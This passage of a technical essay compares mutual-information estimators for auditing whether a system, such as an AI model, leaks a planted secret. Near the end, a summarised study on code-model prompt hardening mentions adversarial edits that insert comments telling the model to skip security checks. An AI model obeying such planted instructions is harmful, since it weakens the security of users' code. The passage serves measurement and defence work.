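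*fastMI* (2022) uses the same re-pairing with a different estimator. It uses re-pairing rather than a formula because formulas usually need large samples, while re-pairing also works with small ones. If secrets and outputs are independent, the real pairing is just another random pairing, so its reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 readings. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) proves that this keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the critic, so a bad critic can make the test miss a leak but can't cause extra false alarms.

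Planting the secrets at random makes the conclusion stronger. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) applies permutation tests to systems whose inputs the investigator controls. The hypothesis to reject is "noninterference", which means that the input has no effect on what the observer sees. If the auditor assigned the secrets at random, a significant result means that the secret affected the output. If the secrets were found in existing data, a third factor could have influenced both the secret and the output.

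With a perfect critic and ten leaking outputs in the held-out sample, the real reading is 0.06. After a shuffle, an output that contains one key is nearly always paired with a different one, so its score is zero, or far below zero if the printed key is among the false candidates. No shuffled reading is likely to come near 0.06, so b is probably zero, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or 0.005, with 200 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

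These are the smallest possible values for those numbers of shuffles. A system that prints the key every time would get the same result, so a tiny p-value can't show that a leak is large. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against the more intuitive formula b/m because it can give zero and causes too many false alarms. With 200 shuffles and a level of 0.005, b/m raises a false alarm in 1% of cases, twice as often as intended. The problem grows with the number of tests. In their example, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. An auditor who tests hundreds of prompts or secrets has the same problem, and needs enough shuffles for the smallest possible p-value to pass the stricter level set by such a correction.

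*Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (Mohamed and Al-Kuwari, 2026) gives a worked example with 200 shuffles. A client sends a quantum computation to a server in encrypted rounds, and the server can't see the content but can count the rounds. In simulations, the secret was one of ten equally likely problems, so it held 3.32 bits, and the number of rounds leaked 1.24 bits in the main configuration. Of 14 configurations, 12 showed a significant leak. One of the other two had an estimate of 0.007 bits with a p-value of 0.39, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that high about 39% of the time.

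They also used the shuffles to correct for bias, by subtracting the average shuffled estimate from the real one. They describe this correction as a heuristic, because the bias under independence may differ from the bias when there is a leak, so they also report a lower bound of 1.10 bits from held-out data. The leak is small, but it accumulates over repeated sessions with the same client. A simulated server identified the exact problem 34% of the time after one session and 73% of the time after 30.

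Comparing the reading with shuffled readings instead of zero matters most when a leak is rare. Suppose the critic detects every leaking output, adding 10 to the score of the matching key, but otherwise gives each secret a meaningless random score with a standard deviation of 0.3. These random scores lower the InfoNCE reading by about 0.064 bits per output on average, because they add confidence without information. Over 1,000 outputs, this is enough to cancel the leak, giving an expected reading of −0.003 bits. An auditor who looks only for a positive reading would pass the system. However, the shuffled readings scatter around −0.07 with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the real reading is more than four standard deviations above their mean.

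For their OpenSSL servers, Gupta and colleagues use a t-test instead. They split the data ten ways to get ten estimates of the mutual information, then test whether the average is above zero. They repeat this for ten models, correct for the number of tests at an overall level of 1%, and declare a leak if at least five of the models find one. On balanced data, their best methods made the right decision about 99% of the time when the timing differences were more than 25 microseconds, and about 68% of the time when they were shorter. MINE and the other existing estimators they tried were right about half the time, which is no better than chance because half the systems in the test leaked.

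A t-test is less suited to a rare leak than a permutation test. If the key escapes in 1% of outputs, ten groups of 100 outputs contain one leaking output each on average, but 37% of groups contain none, and the t-test treats this variation as noise. The expected t is about 3.2, whereas the most significant of ten models has to reach about 4.3 after the correction for multiple tests. In the permutation test, shuffling destroys the high scores, so the irregularity of the leak adds little to the noise against which the leak is measured.

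The permutation test also has two practical conditions. The shuffled data must keep everything about the original except the link being tested. If successive outputs resemble each other, as they may within one conversation, shuffling them individually also breaks up that resemblance and makes the comparison unfair. *Cross Mutual Information* deals with correlated time series by shuffling them in blocks, of five samples in its application. A learned critic also needs enough leaks in its training data. At a leak rate of 0.1%, a training set of 1,000 pairs contains one leak on average, and a network is unlikely to learn what a copied key looks like from one example. The auditor can instead write a critic that checks for the key in plain text or in common encodings, and the test remains valid.

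### The scores behind the average

The noisy bit in the last row of the table has the same reading as the key that escapes in 1% of outputs, but the risks are very different. An observer of the noisy bit gets only a slightly better guess about one bit out of 128. The two cases are easy to tell apart in a histogram of per-output scores. For the noisy bit, almost all scores are close to +0.36 or −0.47. For the rare leak, about 990 scores are at zero and ten are at the 6-bit cap.

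The simplest summary of that histogram is the number of outputs at or near the cap. Ten out of 1,000 suggests a leak rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Counting them also identifies the ten outputs to open, and in this example the auditor can read the key in them. The count doesn't measure how much those outputs reveal. The auditor has to decode the secret to find that out.

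High scores can also occur by luck. If an output is independent of the secret, the true secret is only one of K random draws, and the critic gives it a probability of 1/K on average. It follows that the chance of scoring t bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵗ for any critic. With 64 candidates, up to one output in 64 can therefore reach the cap in a system that doesn't leak. A reckless critic that stakes everything on one candidate at random would produce about 16 such scores in 1,000 outputs, more than the ten from the real leak. (Its average would be terrible, because it would be confidently wrong about the other 984.)

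The permutation test handles this if the auditor compares the number of high scores instead of the average score. The reckless critic gets about 16 high scores both before and after shuffling, while a good critic gets ten before and almost none after.

Planted secrets allow a more direct check, because the auditor can easily generate new false candidates and score the same outputs again with a million candidates each. By the same rule, the chance that any of 1,000 harmless outputs scores 19 bits or more is at most 0.2%, so even one such score is strong evidence of a leak. Adding candidates barely improves the average score as a measure of the leak's size, but it greatly strengthens the evidence from a single output.

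The count can't replace the average, because it misses leaks spread thinly across many outputs. In 1,000 outputs of the noisy-bit system, no score is near the cap, yet the average is 4.5 standard errors above zero. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of leak to expect should test both the count and the average, and correct for having run two tests.

### Leakage tests in hardware security

Engineers who test chips have long treated whether a chip leaks as a separate question from how much it leaks. A chip's power consumption can depend on the secret data it is processing. In the standard check, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), engineers record the power consumption in two groups of runs, for example one with a fixed input and one with random inputs, and compare the two averages at each moment with a t-test. They usually declare a leak wherever the t-value is above 4.5 or below −4.5,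 which would happen by chance about seven times in a million.

Jun and Rohatgi (2013) describe the aim as finding statistically significant leakage, not extracting the key. They argue that detection is much easier and allows a cheap test with clear pass/fail criteria. The test doesn't measure leakage in bits, so it has no equivalent of the batch ceiling. However, a pass has a limited meaning. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015) accept in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* that no standardised programme can guarantee resistance to every attack, and want a test to confirm that the designers took sufficient care. Yet, as Whitnall and Oswald (2019) point out in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, the international standard ISO/IEC 17825:2016 makes TVLA the only measure of whether an implementation is vulnerable to a whole class of attacks.

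A comparison of averages can miss a leak in hardware too. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) measured a chip that runs a small neural network and shuffles the order of its calculations to hide the network's weights. They compared TVLA, which compares averages, with the Anderson-Darling test, which responds to any difference between two distributions, including differences in spread or in the extremes. In one setting with 25,000 recordings per group, TVLA never crossed its threshold, while the Anderson-Darling test crossed an equally strict one at three moments.

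Those three crossings are weaker evidence than the strict threshold makes them seem, because the researchers tested 108,300 moments and chance alone would produce about 0.7 crossings per setting. Their follow-up attack is more convincing. Using the two most prominent moments from the Anderson-Darling test, they recovered the byte of a secret weight that fixes its order of magnitude. With the two most prominent moments from TVLA, the correct value ranked lower over the range of recordings they tried. They attacked only one weight on one chip, but we would expect this result if a countermeasure had removed the leak from the average and left it in the rest of the distribution.

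## Correlated Gaussian variables: what happens when the batch ceiling is removed

The log K limit comes from comparing the true secret with only K candidates, so an estimator can avoid it by using a different formula. Researchers have proposed several such estimators and usually test them on correlated Gaussian variables, whose mutual information has a simple exact formula.

### A secret of twenty numbers

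Suppose the secret is a list of 20 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is a noisy copy of the list. Each output number is ρ times the secret number plus enough independent noise to bring the variance back to 1, so ρ is the correlation between the two. Seeing the output number reduces the variance of the secret number from 1 to 1 − ρ². For normal distributions, the information gained is the logarithm of the factor by which the standard deviation shrinks. With d independent pairs of numbers, this gives

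I(S;Y) = −(d/2) log₂(1 − ρ²).

The mutual information in nats is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), where d is the number of pairs and ρ is the correlation within each pair. With d = 20 and ρ = 0.795, each pair leaks 0.72 bits and all 20 together leak 14.4 bits, or 10 nats. With a batch size of 64, the InfoNCE estimate can't exceed 6 bits, or 4.16 nats.

Poole and colleagues took this test from the paper that introduced MINE and added a harder version that multiplies the outputs by a random matrix and cubes the results. Both steps are reversible, so the leak is still 14.4 bits, but the critic has to learn a more complicated relationship.

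### Two bounds without the ceiling

Let r(s,y) be the positive number that the critic gives a pair as its estimate of the density ratio. The Donsker-Varadhan bound, which MINE uses, is

E_real[log₂ r] − log₂ E_unrelated[r].

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs whose secret and output are independent. Dividing r by its average over independent pairs turns it into the density ratio of some joint distribution R, which may differ from the real one, P. The bound then equals I(S;Y) − D(P‖R), so it is a lower bound that reaches the true value when the critic's ratios are proportional to the real ones. It has no log K ceiling because the subtracted term no longer includes the real pair.

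The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the second logarithm with the straight line that touches it at 1:

E_real[log₂ r] − 1.443 (E_unrelated[r] − 1).

The line is above the logarithm everywhere else, so for the same critic the NWJ bound is never higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound. The NWJ bound reaches the true value only if the critic has learned the density ratios, including their overall level.

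NWJ uses only plain averages, so its finite-sample estimates match the bound's true value on average and, on average, don't exceed the mutual information. MINE loses this guarantee because it takes the logarithm of a sample average. Poole and colleagues show how to restore it while training the critic in the same way. The auditor replaces the logarithm with its tangent line at a chosen value a, such as a running average from earlier batches. Any positive a gives a valid lower bound if it doesn't depend on the pairs being scored, and a good choice makes the bound tight.

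### Why the readings become erratic

For a copied 20-bit secret, a perfect critic gives a matching pair a ratio of 2²⁰ and every other pair a ratio of 0, so the true average over unrelated pairs is 1. If an auditor estimates that average from a sample of 1,000 unrelated pairs, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them match. The estimated average is then 0 and the NWJ reading is 21.4 bits, more than the secret contains. About once in a thousand samples, one pair matches by chance, which raises the average to 1,049 and drops the reading to −1,491 bits. The readings average 20 bits over many samples, but an auditor who takes only one will almost certainly get 21.4.

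The Donsker-Varadhan estimate is infinite when there is no match, because the formula subtracts the logarithm of zero. A less extreme critic, which scores matches 100 and everything else 0, gives 144 bits. With unlimited data, the same critic would give the correct value of 20 bits.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this problem grows exponentially with the leak. Their proof has three steps:

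1. The density ratio averages 1 over unrelated pairs, so its variance there is the average of its square, minus 1.
2. Weighting unrelated pairs by their density ratio gives the distribution of real pairs. The average of the squared ratio over unrelated pairs therefore equals the average of the ratio itself over real pairs.
3. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, which for real pairs is the mutual information. The average ratio over real pairs is therefore at least 2 to the power of I(S;Y) in bits.

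With n independent unrelated pairs, the variance of the average is at least (2ᴵ − 1)/n. For a leak of 14.4 bits, 2ᴵ is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. The auditor therefore needs at least about 22,000 unrelated pairs to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 1, which is as large as the average itself. Each additional bit of leakage doubles this number. Song and Ermon point out that InfoNCE needs a batch of about the same size to raise its ceiling to the true value. The number of samples needed therefore still grows exponentially with the leakage when the ceiling is removed.

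A copied secret with equally likely values has this minimum variance. The Gaussian list has a much larger variance. Its average density ratio over real pairs is (1 − ρ²)⁻ᵈ, or about 485 million, which is the square of 2ᴵ. Half of the average ratio over unrelated pairs comes from fewer than one pair in 44,000. A batch of 64 real pairs can be recombined into 4,032 unrelated ones, so more than nine batches in ten contain none of those rare pairs.

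### Trading variance for bias

Poole and colleagues propose a compromise between InfoNCE and NWJ. InfoNCE divides the true candidate's exponential by the batch average, m(y). The interpolated bound divides it by

α m(y) + (1 − α) q(y),

where α is between 0 and 1, and q(y) is a learned estimate of what the average would be over all possible secrets. The true candidate contributes α/K of its own exponential to this denominator, so the fraction can't exceed K/α and its logarithm can't exceed log₂(K/α). With K = 64 and α = 0.01, that is 12.6 bits. Setting α to 1 gives InfoNCE, and setting it to 0 gives NWJ.

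For α below 1, the formula also needs a correction like the one in NWJ, calculated from the same fraction, but for an output unrelated to any of the candidates. With the correction, it is a lower bound for every α. Poole and colleagues give log(K/α) as the ceiling of the whole bound, but the correction can add as much as 1.44 bits. Ryu and colleagues object that a formula they call α-InfoNCE isn't a lower bound, but their version leaves out the correction, so the objection doesn't apply to the interpolated bound.

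When Poole and colleagues tuned each method separately, with batch sizes of up to 512, the interpolated bound gave 12.8 of the 14.4 bits, NWJ gave 11.5 and InfoNCE gave 8.7. On the cubed version, the three gave 11.8, 10.0 and 6.9 bits respectively. An auditor can tune α without knowing the true leak by trying several values, keeping the one that gives the highest bound, and recalculating the bound on fresh pairs. This works because none of the bounds exceeds the true value on average. It would be a mistake with an estimator that can overestimate on average.

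Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, is of that kind. It uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula but clips the critic's ratio to between e^−τ and e^τ when averaging over unrelated pairs. The ratios for real pairs are not clipped. The variance of a clipped ratio can't exceed (e^τ − e^−τ)²/4, however large the leak, which is 1.4 for τ = 1 and about 5,500 for τ = 5. (Song and Ermon's theorem omits the square.)

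Clipping biases the estimate because it removes the rare high ratios that should make up most of the average. For a copied 20-bit secret, the SMILE estimate is 27.2 bits with a perfect critic, unlimited data and τ = 5, so SMILE is not a lower bound. Song and Ermon put "lower-bound" in quotation marks when they spell out its name.

The following table shows their results for a leak of 14.4 bits and a batch size of 64, converted from nats to bits. In the cubed version, they cubed each output number without first mixing the numbers together. They list the size of each bias but not its direction.

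| Estimator | Lower bound on average? | Bias, Gaussian (bits) | Standard deviation, Gaussian (bits) | Bias, cubed (bits) | Standard deviation, cubed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Yes | 8.5 | under 0.1 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| NWJ | Yes | 4.3 | 14 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | No | 0.04 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | No | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| SMILE without clipping | No | 0.3 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
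| Generative model (flow) | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

The NWJ figure of 14 bits is only a rough guide, because the statistics Song and Ermon list for it are inconsistent. The mean squared error should equal the variance plus the squared bias, but the listed value is less than a third of the variance alone.

Clipping explains only part of SMILE's advantage over NWJ, because even without it the standard deviation falls from NWJ's 14 bits to 1.8. SMILE trains its critic as a classifier to distinguish real pairs from unrelated ones, which is more stable than training directly on the NWJ bound. Poole and colleagues had found the same, and they put the classifier's density ratios into the NWJ formula so that the result was still a lower bound.

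The bias for τ = 1 is only 0.04 bits, probably because two errors happen to cancel. With that setting, a perfect critic would give an estimate about 1.4 bits too high on the Gaussian list, so the trained critic must have underestimated the ratios by about as much. On the cubed version, the same setting is off by 3.1 bits. An auditor who doesn't know the true leak can't tell whether the errors have cancelled.

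For the generative approach in the last row of the table, Song and Ermon modeled the probabilities of a secret, an output and a pair separately, then calculated the density ratio from the three models. The models were normalizing flows, networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. This approach did well on the plain Gaussian list but had a larger bias than SMILE on the cubed version. Its standard deviation of 0.6 bits on the plain list is what we would expect from averaging the exact log-ratios of 64 real pairs, so little of it comes from the models.

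### Learning the density ratio itself

InfoNCE leaves an unknown factor in the density ratios for each output. Ryu and colleagues propose InfoNCE-anchor, which removes this factor by adding "no true match" as a possible answer in the matching game.

The critic sees an output and K candidates. The true secret is in each of the K positions with probability 1/(K + ν), and with probability ν/(K + ν) it isn't there at all. Ryu and colleagues set ν to 1. The classifier then gives position i the probability

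rᵢ / (ν + Σⱼ rⱼ),

and gives "no true match" the probability ν / (ν + Σⱼ rⱼ). Because ν is a fixed number, the critic can no longer multiply all its ratios by the same factor without changing the probabilities.

In the system with four equally likely passwords, suppose the output is "D" and the candidates are D, B, A and C. The correct density ratio is 4 for D and 0 for the others, so the probability that D is the true match is 4/5, and the probability that it is there by chance is 1/5. A critic that gave D a ratio of 400 would raise the probability of a true match to 400/401. Ordinary InfoNCE wouldn't penalize this overestimate, but InfoNCE-anchor does, because D is there by chance in a fifth of such candidate sets.

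The InfoNCE-anchor reading is the average of log₂ r over real pairs. For the four passwords, a perfect critic gives 2 bits at every batch size, whereas InfoNCE with K = 4 gives 1.32. The formula has no term for unrelated pairs, so it avoids the variance problem of Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ, but it also does not penalize ratios that are too high. A critic that doubled every ratio would raise the reading by one bit. The reading is therefore an estimate, not a lower bound. An auditor who needs a lower bound can put the learned ratios into the NWJ formula, at the expense of higher variance.

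Ryu and colleagues tested InfoNCE-anchor in October 2025 on a benchmark by Lee and Rhee with three kinds of data: Gaussian variables, images of handwritten digits, and film reviews converted to vectors by the language model BERT. The true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits in steps of 2. They used a batch size of 64 and averaged over 20 runs. InfoNCE-anchor gave the estimates closest to the true values on all three kinds of data. A version with only one candidate did about as well on the Gaussian variables but worse on images and text, so using more candidates still helps the critic learn. The test stopped at 10 bits, so it doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a leak of 20 bits from one of 128.

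They also used the learned ratios to predict which pairs of proteins interact. This is closer to an auditor's search for individual leaking outputs, which InfoNCE can't do because the unknown factor makes scores for different outputs impossible to compare. InfoNCE-anchor ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one 80% of the time for one group of proteins and 97% for another. The one-candidate version did so 77% and 95% of the time. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially in the first group, where the standard deviations were 6 and 8 percentage points.

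### Checking an estimator when the truth is unknown

In 2019, Song and Ermon proposed three tests of basic rules that an estimator should obey even when the exact mutual information is unknown, as it is for two halves of a photograph. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the output gains a processed copy of something it already contains, and should double when two independent copies of the problem are combined.

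The tests used images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The output was the top few rows of an image, and the estimator measured how much those rows revealed about the whole image. The second test added another copy of the image showing three fewer rows, which contains no new information. The third test used two different images.

None of the estimators passed all three tests. InfoNCE, SMILE and MINE gave estimates near zero for independent variables but failed the doubling test unless the output showed very few rows. With more rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one. The generative model, this time a variational autoencoder, almost exactly doubled its estimate in the doubling test but failed the test with independent variables.

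A further experiment used random rotations of the digits instead of hidden rows. The InfoNCE reading for two images together was 1.00 times the reading for one, as we would expect if both had reached the log K ceiling. The ratio was 1.50 for SMILE with τ = 5 and 2.09 for MINE. But MINE's reading also rose by 30% in the test where nothing new had been added, so its near-doubling here isn't good evidence of accuracy.

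An auditor can easily run the doubling test by planting two independent secrets and measuring their leakage separately and then together. A combined reading well below the sum of the separate readings suggests saturation, provided that the system leaks each secret just as much when both are present. Passing the test doesn't show that the readings are correct, because an estimator that always returns half the true leakage would also pass.

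### The July 2026 benchmark

The most recent broad comparison is *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, by Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026). They tested InfoNCE, MINE and NWJ against two estimators based on distances between neighbouring data points (KSG and WKL) and two based on diffusion models (MINDE-C and MINDE-J). They used artificial distributions with up to 14.4 bits of mutual information, larger problems with up to 185 bits, and real images paired so that the true mutual information was known. They concluded that there is "no universal winner".

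InfoNCE, MINE and NWJ all failed to measure large amounts of information. For small amounts, they were accurate with as few as 500 samples. MINE and NWJ do not have InfoNCE's batch ceiling, but their estimates were not better overall. With one-dimensional variables and 10,000 samples, the average error was 1.5 bits for InfoNCE, 2.0 for MINE and 2.2 for NWJ, each with its best network size. The neighbour-based methods did better than all three in one to three dimensions and needed much less computation.

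The diffusion-based estimators did best on large leaks. MINDE-C gradually adds noise to one of the variables, say the secret, and trains a network to remove the noise, both with and without access to the output. The more the output helps, the more information it contains about the secret. MINDE-C adds up the difference between the two cases over all noise levels and converts the total into mutual information. It doesn't use a list of candidates, so it has no log K ceiling. But the estimate isn't a lower bound, and errors in the network can make it too high or too low.

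On a Gaussian problem with 64 dimensions, 100,000 training samples and a true mutual information of 185 bits, MINDE-C estimated about 144 bits. Foresti and colleagues then transformed each number so that its distribution was uniform instead of normal. This transformation is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged, but the estimate fell to about 72 bits. An estimate of a system's leakage can therefore halve when only the format of the data changes.

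MINDE-C also loses information in very fine detail, because the data it works with always contain some noise. For example, a single pair of Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999999 has about the same mutual information as our list of 20 pairs, 14.4 bits. Almost all of it is in tiny differences between the two numbers, and a little noise destroys most of it. Even without noise, ordinary computer arithmetic can be too imprecise for such cases. Foresti and colleagues calculate that a correlation one millionth below 1, a gap roughly equal to the precision of 32-bit numbers, gives only 9.5 bits of mutual information. They suggest this is one reason every method they tested levelled off on low-dimensional problems, including simple Gaussian ones.

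Generative methods can also indicate a leak where there is none. In one test on image data with no mutual information, MINDE-J was off by 5.9 bits, while MINDE-C was off by 0.1 and InfoNCE, MINE and NWJ by less than 0.01. Generative methods needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. An auditor who uses one to detect leaks should compare its estimate with estimates from shuffled pairs.

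One of the artificial problems resembles the assistant that prints its key in 1% of outputs. Most pairs are the same uninformative symbol, and a few carry a lot of information. The log density ratio varies so much from pair to pair that even a perfect critic gives an unreliable average. In practice, the estimators tended not to learn the rare informative pairs at all, so their estimates were biased.

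InfoNCE, MINE and NWJ benefited most from compressing the data first. On raw images of handwritten digits, paired so that the two images had only their digit in common (3.3 bits of mutual information), MINE was off by 0.6 bits and NWJ by 2.0. InfoNCE, which used a joint critic, didn't finish within the time limit. On the raw pixels of colour photographs, also paired by class, the estimators failed completely. But when Foresti and colleagues first used another network to reduce each photograph to 16 numbers, InfoNCE, MINE, NWJ and the neighbour-based KSG were all accurate to within 0.05 bits. With 512 numbers per photograph, InfoNCE, MINE and NWJ were still accurate to within 0.1 bits, while both diffusion-based methods became numerically unstable.

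These photographs shared at most 3.3 bits, so compression solved the problem of complicated data but not the problem of large leaks. An auditor who wants a lower bound can safely compress the output, because processing an output can't add information about the secret. A valid lower bound for the compressed output is therefore also valid for the original. But if the compression discards the feature that reveals the secret, the estimate can fall to zero while the system still leaks. For instance, a network that summarizes the meaning of a reply might discard the exact digits of a key.

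## A reading of 13.7 nats from a small code benchmark: the limit set by the number of samples

Unlike researchers running the Gaussian tests, someone auditing a real model usually has a fixed set of data and no known answer to check against. In *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, Tai (June 2026) used MINE to estimate a mutual information of 13.70 nats (19.8 bits) from only 164 programming problems. A nearest-neighbour estimator gave 3.66 nats (5.3 bits) for the same data.

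### What the study measured

Prompt hardening filters a model's instructions so that small edits to them have less effect. Tai's edits included replacing a verb with a synonym ("Check" becomes "Verify"), renaming variables, and adding comments with instructions to skip security checks. People often judge a filter by whether the model's code still passes its tests. Tai argues that this isn't enough, because a filter that keeps the task intact must also keep some of what the original and edited prompts have in common.

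CodeLlama, a model for writing code, attempted each of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark twice, once from the original prompt and once from an edited one. The study has no planted secret, so Tai treated the code from the original prompt as the secret and the code from the edited prompt as the output. To turn each piece of code into numbers, Tai fed it back into the model on its own and took the model's internal state after the last token. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, then reduced that state to eight numbers.

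For synonym edits, MINE gave a mutual information of 13.70 nats between the two versions of the code and 12.41 nats (17.9 bits) between the original and edited prompts. The nearest-neighbour estimates were 3.66 nats (5.3 bits) for the code and 3.60 nats (5.2 bits) for the prompts. All four estimates come from 164 pairs.

The model writes each piece of code from its prompt alone, so the two pieces of code can't share more information than the two prompts do. MINE nevertheless gave a higher reading for the code than for the prompts. This doesn't strictly contradict the rule, because the rule applies to the full prompts and Tai measured eight-number summaries of them, but it is a reason for caution.

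A high value here doesn't indicate a leak in the usual sense either. An edit with no effect would leave the two pieces of code identical, making their mutual information as high as possible. Tai calls the quantity "retention" and says that it doesn't measure whether an attack succeeds. The prompt readings have the same ambiguity. A filter that deletes comments raised MINE's highest prompt reading from 17.8 to 26.4 bits, probably because it also deleted the attacker's comments, making the two prompts more alike. The filter reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the kind of edit Tai had made from 79% to 39%, where guessing gives 25%.

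Tests on shuffled pairs gave direct evidence that MINE's estimates were too high. When Tai shuffled the pairs in seven of the study's comparisons, MINE still gave between 3.3 and 5.9 bits instead of about zero. The nearest-neighbour estimates for shuffled pairs were within 0.2 bits of zero. Each MINE training step used all 164 pairs, which left no held-out pairs to guard against memorisation.

Tai also tested MINE on Gaussian variables whose mutual information was known, and its error was at most 0.3 bits when the true value was above 0.6 bits. But that test used 1,200 samples and went no higher than 2.2 bits, so it gives little evidence that a reading of 19.8 bits from 164 samples is accurate. Tai uses the readings to compare conditions and doesn't claim that their absolute values are correct.

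### How the nearest-neighbour estimator works

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published this estimator in 2004. It has no critic and needs no training. For each of the N pairs, the analyst does the following:

1. Measure how far away every other pair is, using either the distance between the two secrets or the distance between the two outputs, whichever is larger.
2. Find the distance r to the k-th nearest pair. Tai set k to 3.
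3. Count the pairs whose secrets are within r, whatever their outputs. Call this number a.
4. Count the pairs whose outputs are within r, whatever their secrets. Call this number b.

About k/N of all pairs are close to a given pair in both secret and output. If secrets and outputs were independent, we would expect a fraction of (a/N) × (b/N). Dividing the observed fraction by the expected one gives kN/(ab), an estimate of the density ratio near that pair. The average of its logarithm over all pairs estimates the mutual information.

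With 164 pairs and k = 3, suppose that 22 secrets and 22 outputs lie within r. The ratio is then about 1, which indicates no information. If only three secrets and three outputs lie within r, the ratio is 55, or 5.8 bits. The exact formula replaces the logarithms with the digamma function ψ, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for small counts:

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(a + 1) + ψ(b + 1)], in nats.

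The counts a and b can't be much smaller than k, because the k nearest pairs are close in both respects. This gives the estimator its own ceiling. If no distances are tied, the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), which is 3.84 nats, or 5.5 bits, for 164 pairs and k = 3.

Tai's estimates of 3.66 and 3.60 nats are close to this ceiling. Two other comparisons in the study both gave 3.84 nats, even though their MINE readings differed by 14 bits. In a run with 50 problems, the ceiling falls to 2.65 nats, which was also the highest nearest-neighbour estimate.

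The low nearest-neighbour estimates therefore don't show that the true value is low. Tai treats the difference between the estimators as a sign that MINE's highest readings are unreliable, and the shuffled pairs support that conclusion. But an estimator that can't exceed 5.5 bits would differ from a reading of 19.8 bits whatever the true value was. The nearest-neighbour estimate is also a poor test of a filter, because it could stay near its ceiling even if the filter reduced the shared information from 100 bits to 10.

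### What 164 samples can guarantee

A better estimator can't fully solve this problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on every method of computing a lower bound from samples.

Suppose a method turns N pairs into a number, and that for every possible distribution this number is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for any N of 50 or more, and whatever distribution the data come from, the number is at most

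2 ln N + 5 nats, or 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits,

at least 96% of the time.

To see why, suppose an auditor collects 164 outputs from a system that prints a random 128-bit key each time, and all the keys differ. A second system picks each key at random from a fixed list of a million random 128-bit keys, so it leaks at most log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. Its 164 outputs form 13,366 pairs that could match, so the chance of any repeat is about 1.3%. Without a repeat, the auditor can't distinguish its outputs from those of the system that leaks 128 bits.

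A valid method must give 19.9 bits or less for the system with the list at least 99% of the time. Because the two systems' data nearly always look the same, it must also give 19.9 bits or less for the 128-bit system at least 97.7% of the time. Repeats become likely only when N² is comparable to the length of the list. N samples without a repeat therefore can't distinguish an enormous set of possible values from one that is only somewhat larger than N².

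McAllester and Stratos prove this for any distribution using the entropy of the secret. They keep the kN² most likely values and replace all the rarer ones with kN² equally likely values that have the same total probability. (Their k is an adjustable number, unrelated to nearest neighbours.) The new distribution has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). A sample could reveal the change only if one of the rarer values came up twice, which has a probability of at most 0.505/k. A method whose lower bound holds 99% of the time for the new distribution must therefore give at most ln(2kN²) for the original one with a probability of at least 0.99 − 1.01/k. Setting k to 34 gives the 96% in the theorem and makes ln(2k) about 4.2, which they round up to 5. The result also applies to mutual information, because it can't exceed the entropy of the secret.

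They also prove a stricter limit of ln N for methods that compare samples from two distributions, P and Q, and make no assumptions about either. Replacing a fraction 1/N of Q with P makes the divergence of P from the altered Q at most ln N. But N samples from the altered Q have at least a one in four chance of including none from the added P, and then they look exactly like samples from Q. A method that overstates the divergence at most 1% of the time on the altered Q can therefore exceed ln N at most 4% of the time on Q. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, restate this limit for N samples from each distribution and conclude that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

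This stricter limit applies to a guarantee for MINE that rests only on the Donsker-Varadhan formula, because the formula holds for any two distributions. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that far fewer samples were enough. McAllester and Stratos trace the claim to a mistake in the proof, which applied a standard inequality for bounded variables to the critic's score even though the formula averages the exponential of that score. The range of the exponential grows exponentially with the range of the score, and so does the number of samples needed.

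### Testing the 13.7 nats

For N = 164, ln N is 5.1 nats (7.4 bits), well below MINE's reading of 13.70 nats. The limit for mutual information in general is 2 × 5.1 + 5 = 15.2 nats (21.9 bits), just above the reading, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a reading from a valid method. However, the argument with the list works for any distribution if the list contains random pairs of secrets and outputs, and it shows that a valid method would exceed 13.70 nats in at most about 2.5% of samples.

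Other readings in the study are above the limit:

| Data and what MINE measured | Number of problems | MINE reading (bits) | Limit for a valid bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, synonym edits | 164 | 19.8 | 21.9 |
| Code, average over nine versions of the synonym edit | 164 | 23.6 | 21.9 |
| Prompts to the model Qwen after the combined filter, highest reading | 164 | 45.7 | 21.9 |
| Code, highest reading for any kind of edit, average of three runs | 50 | 30.4 | 18.5 |

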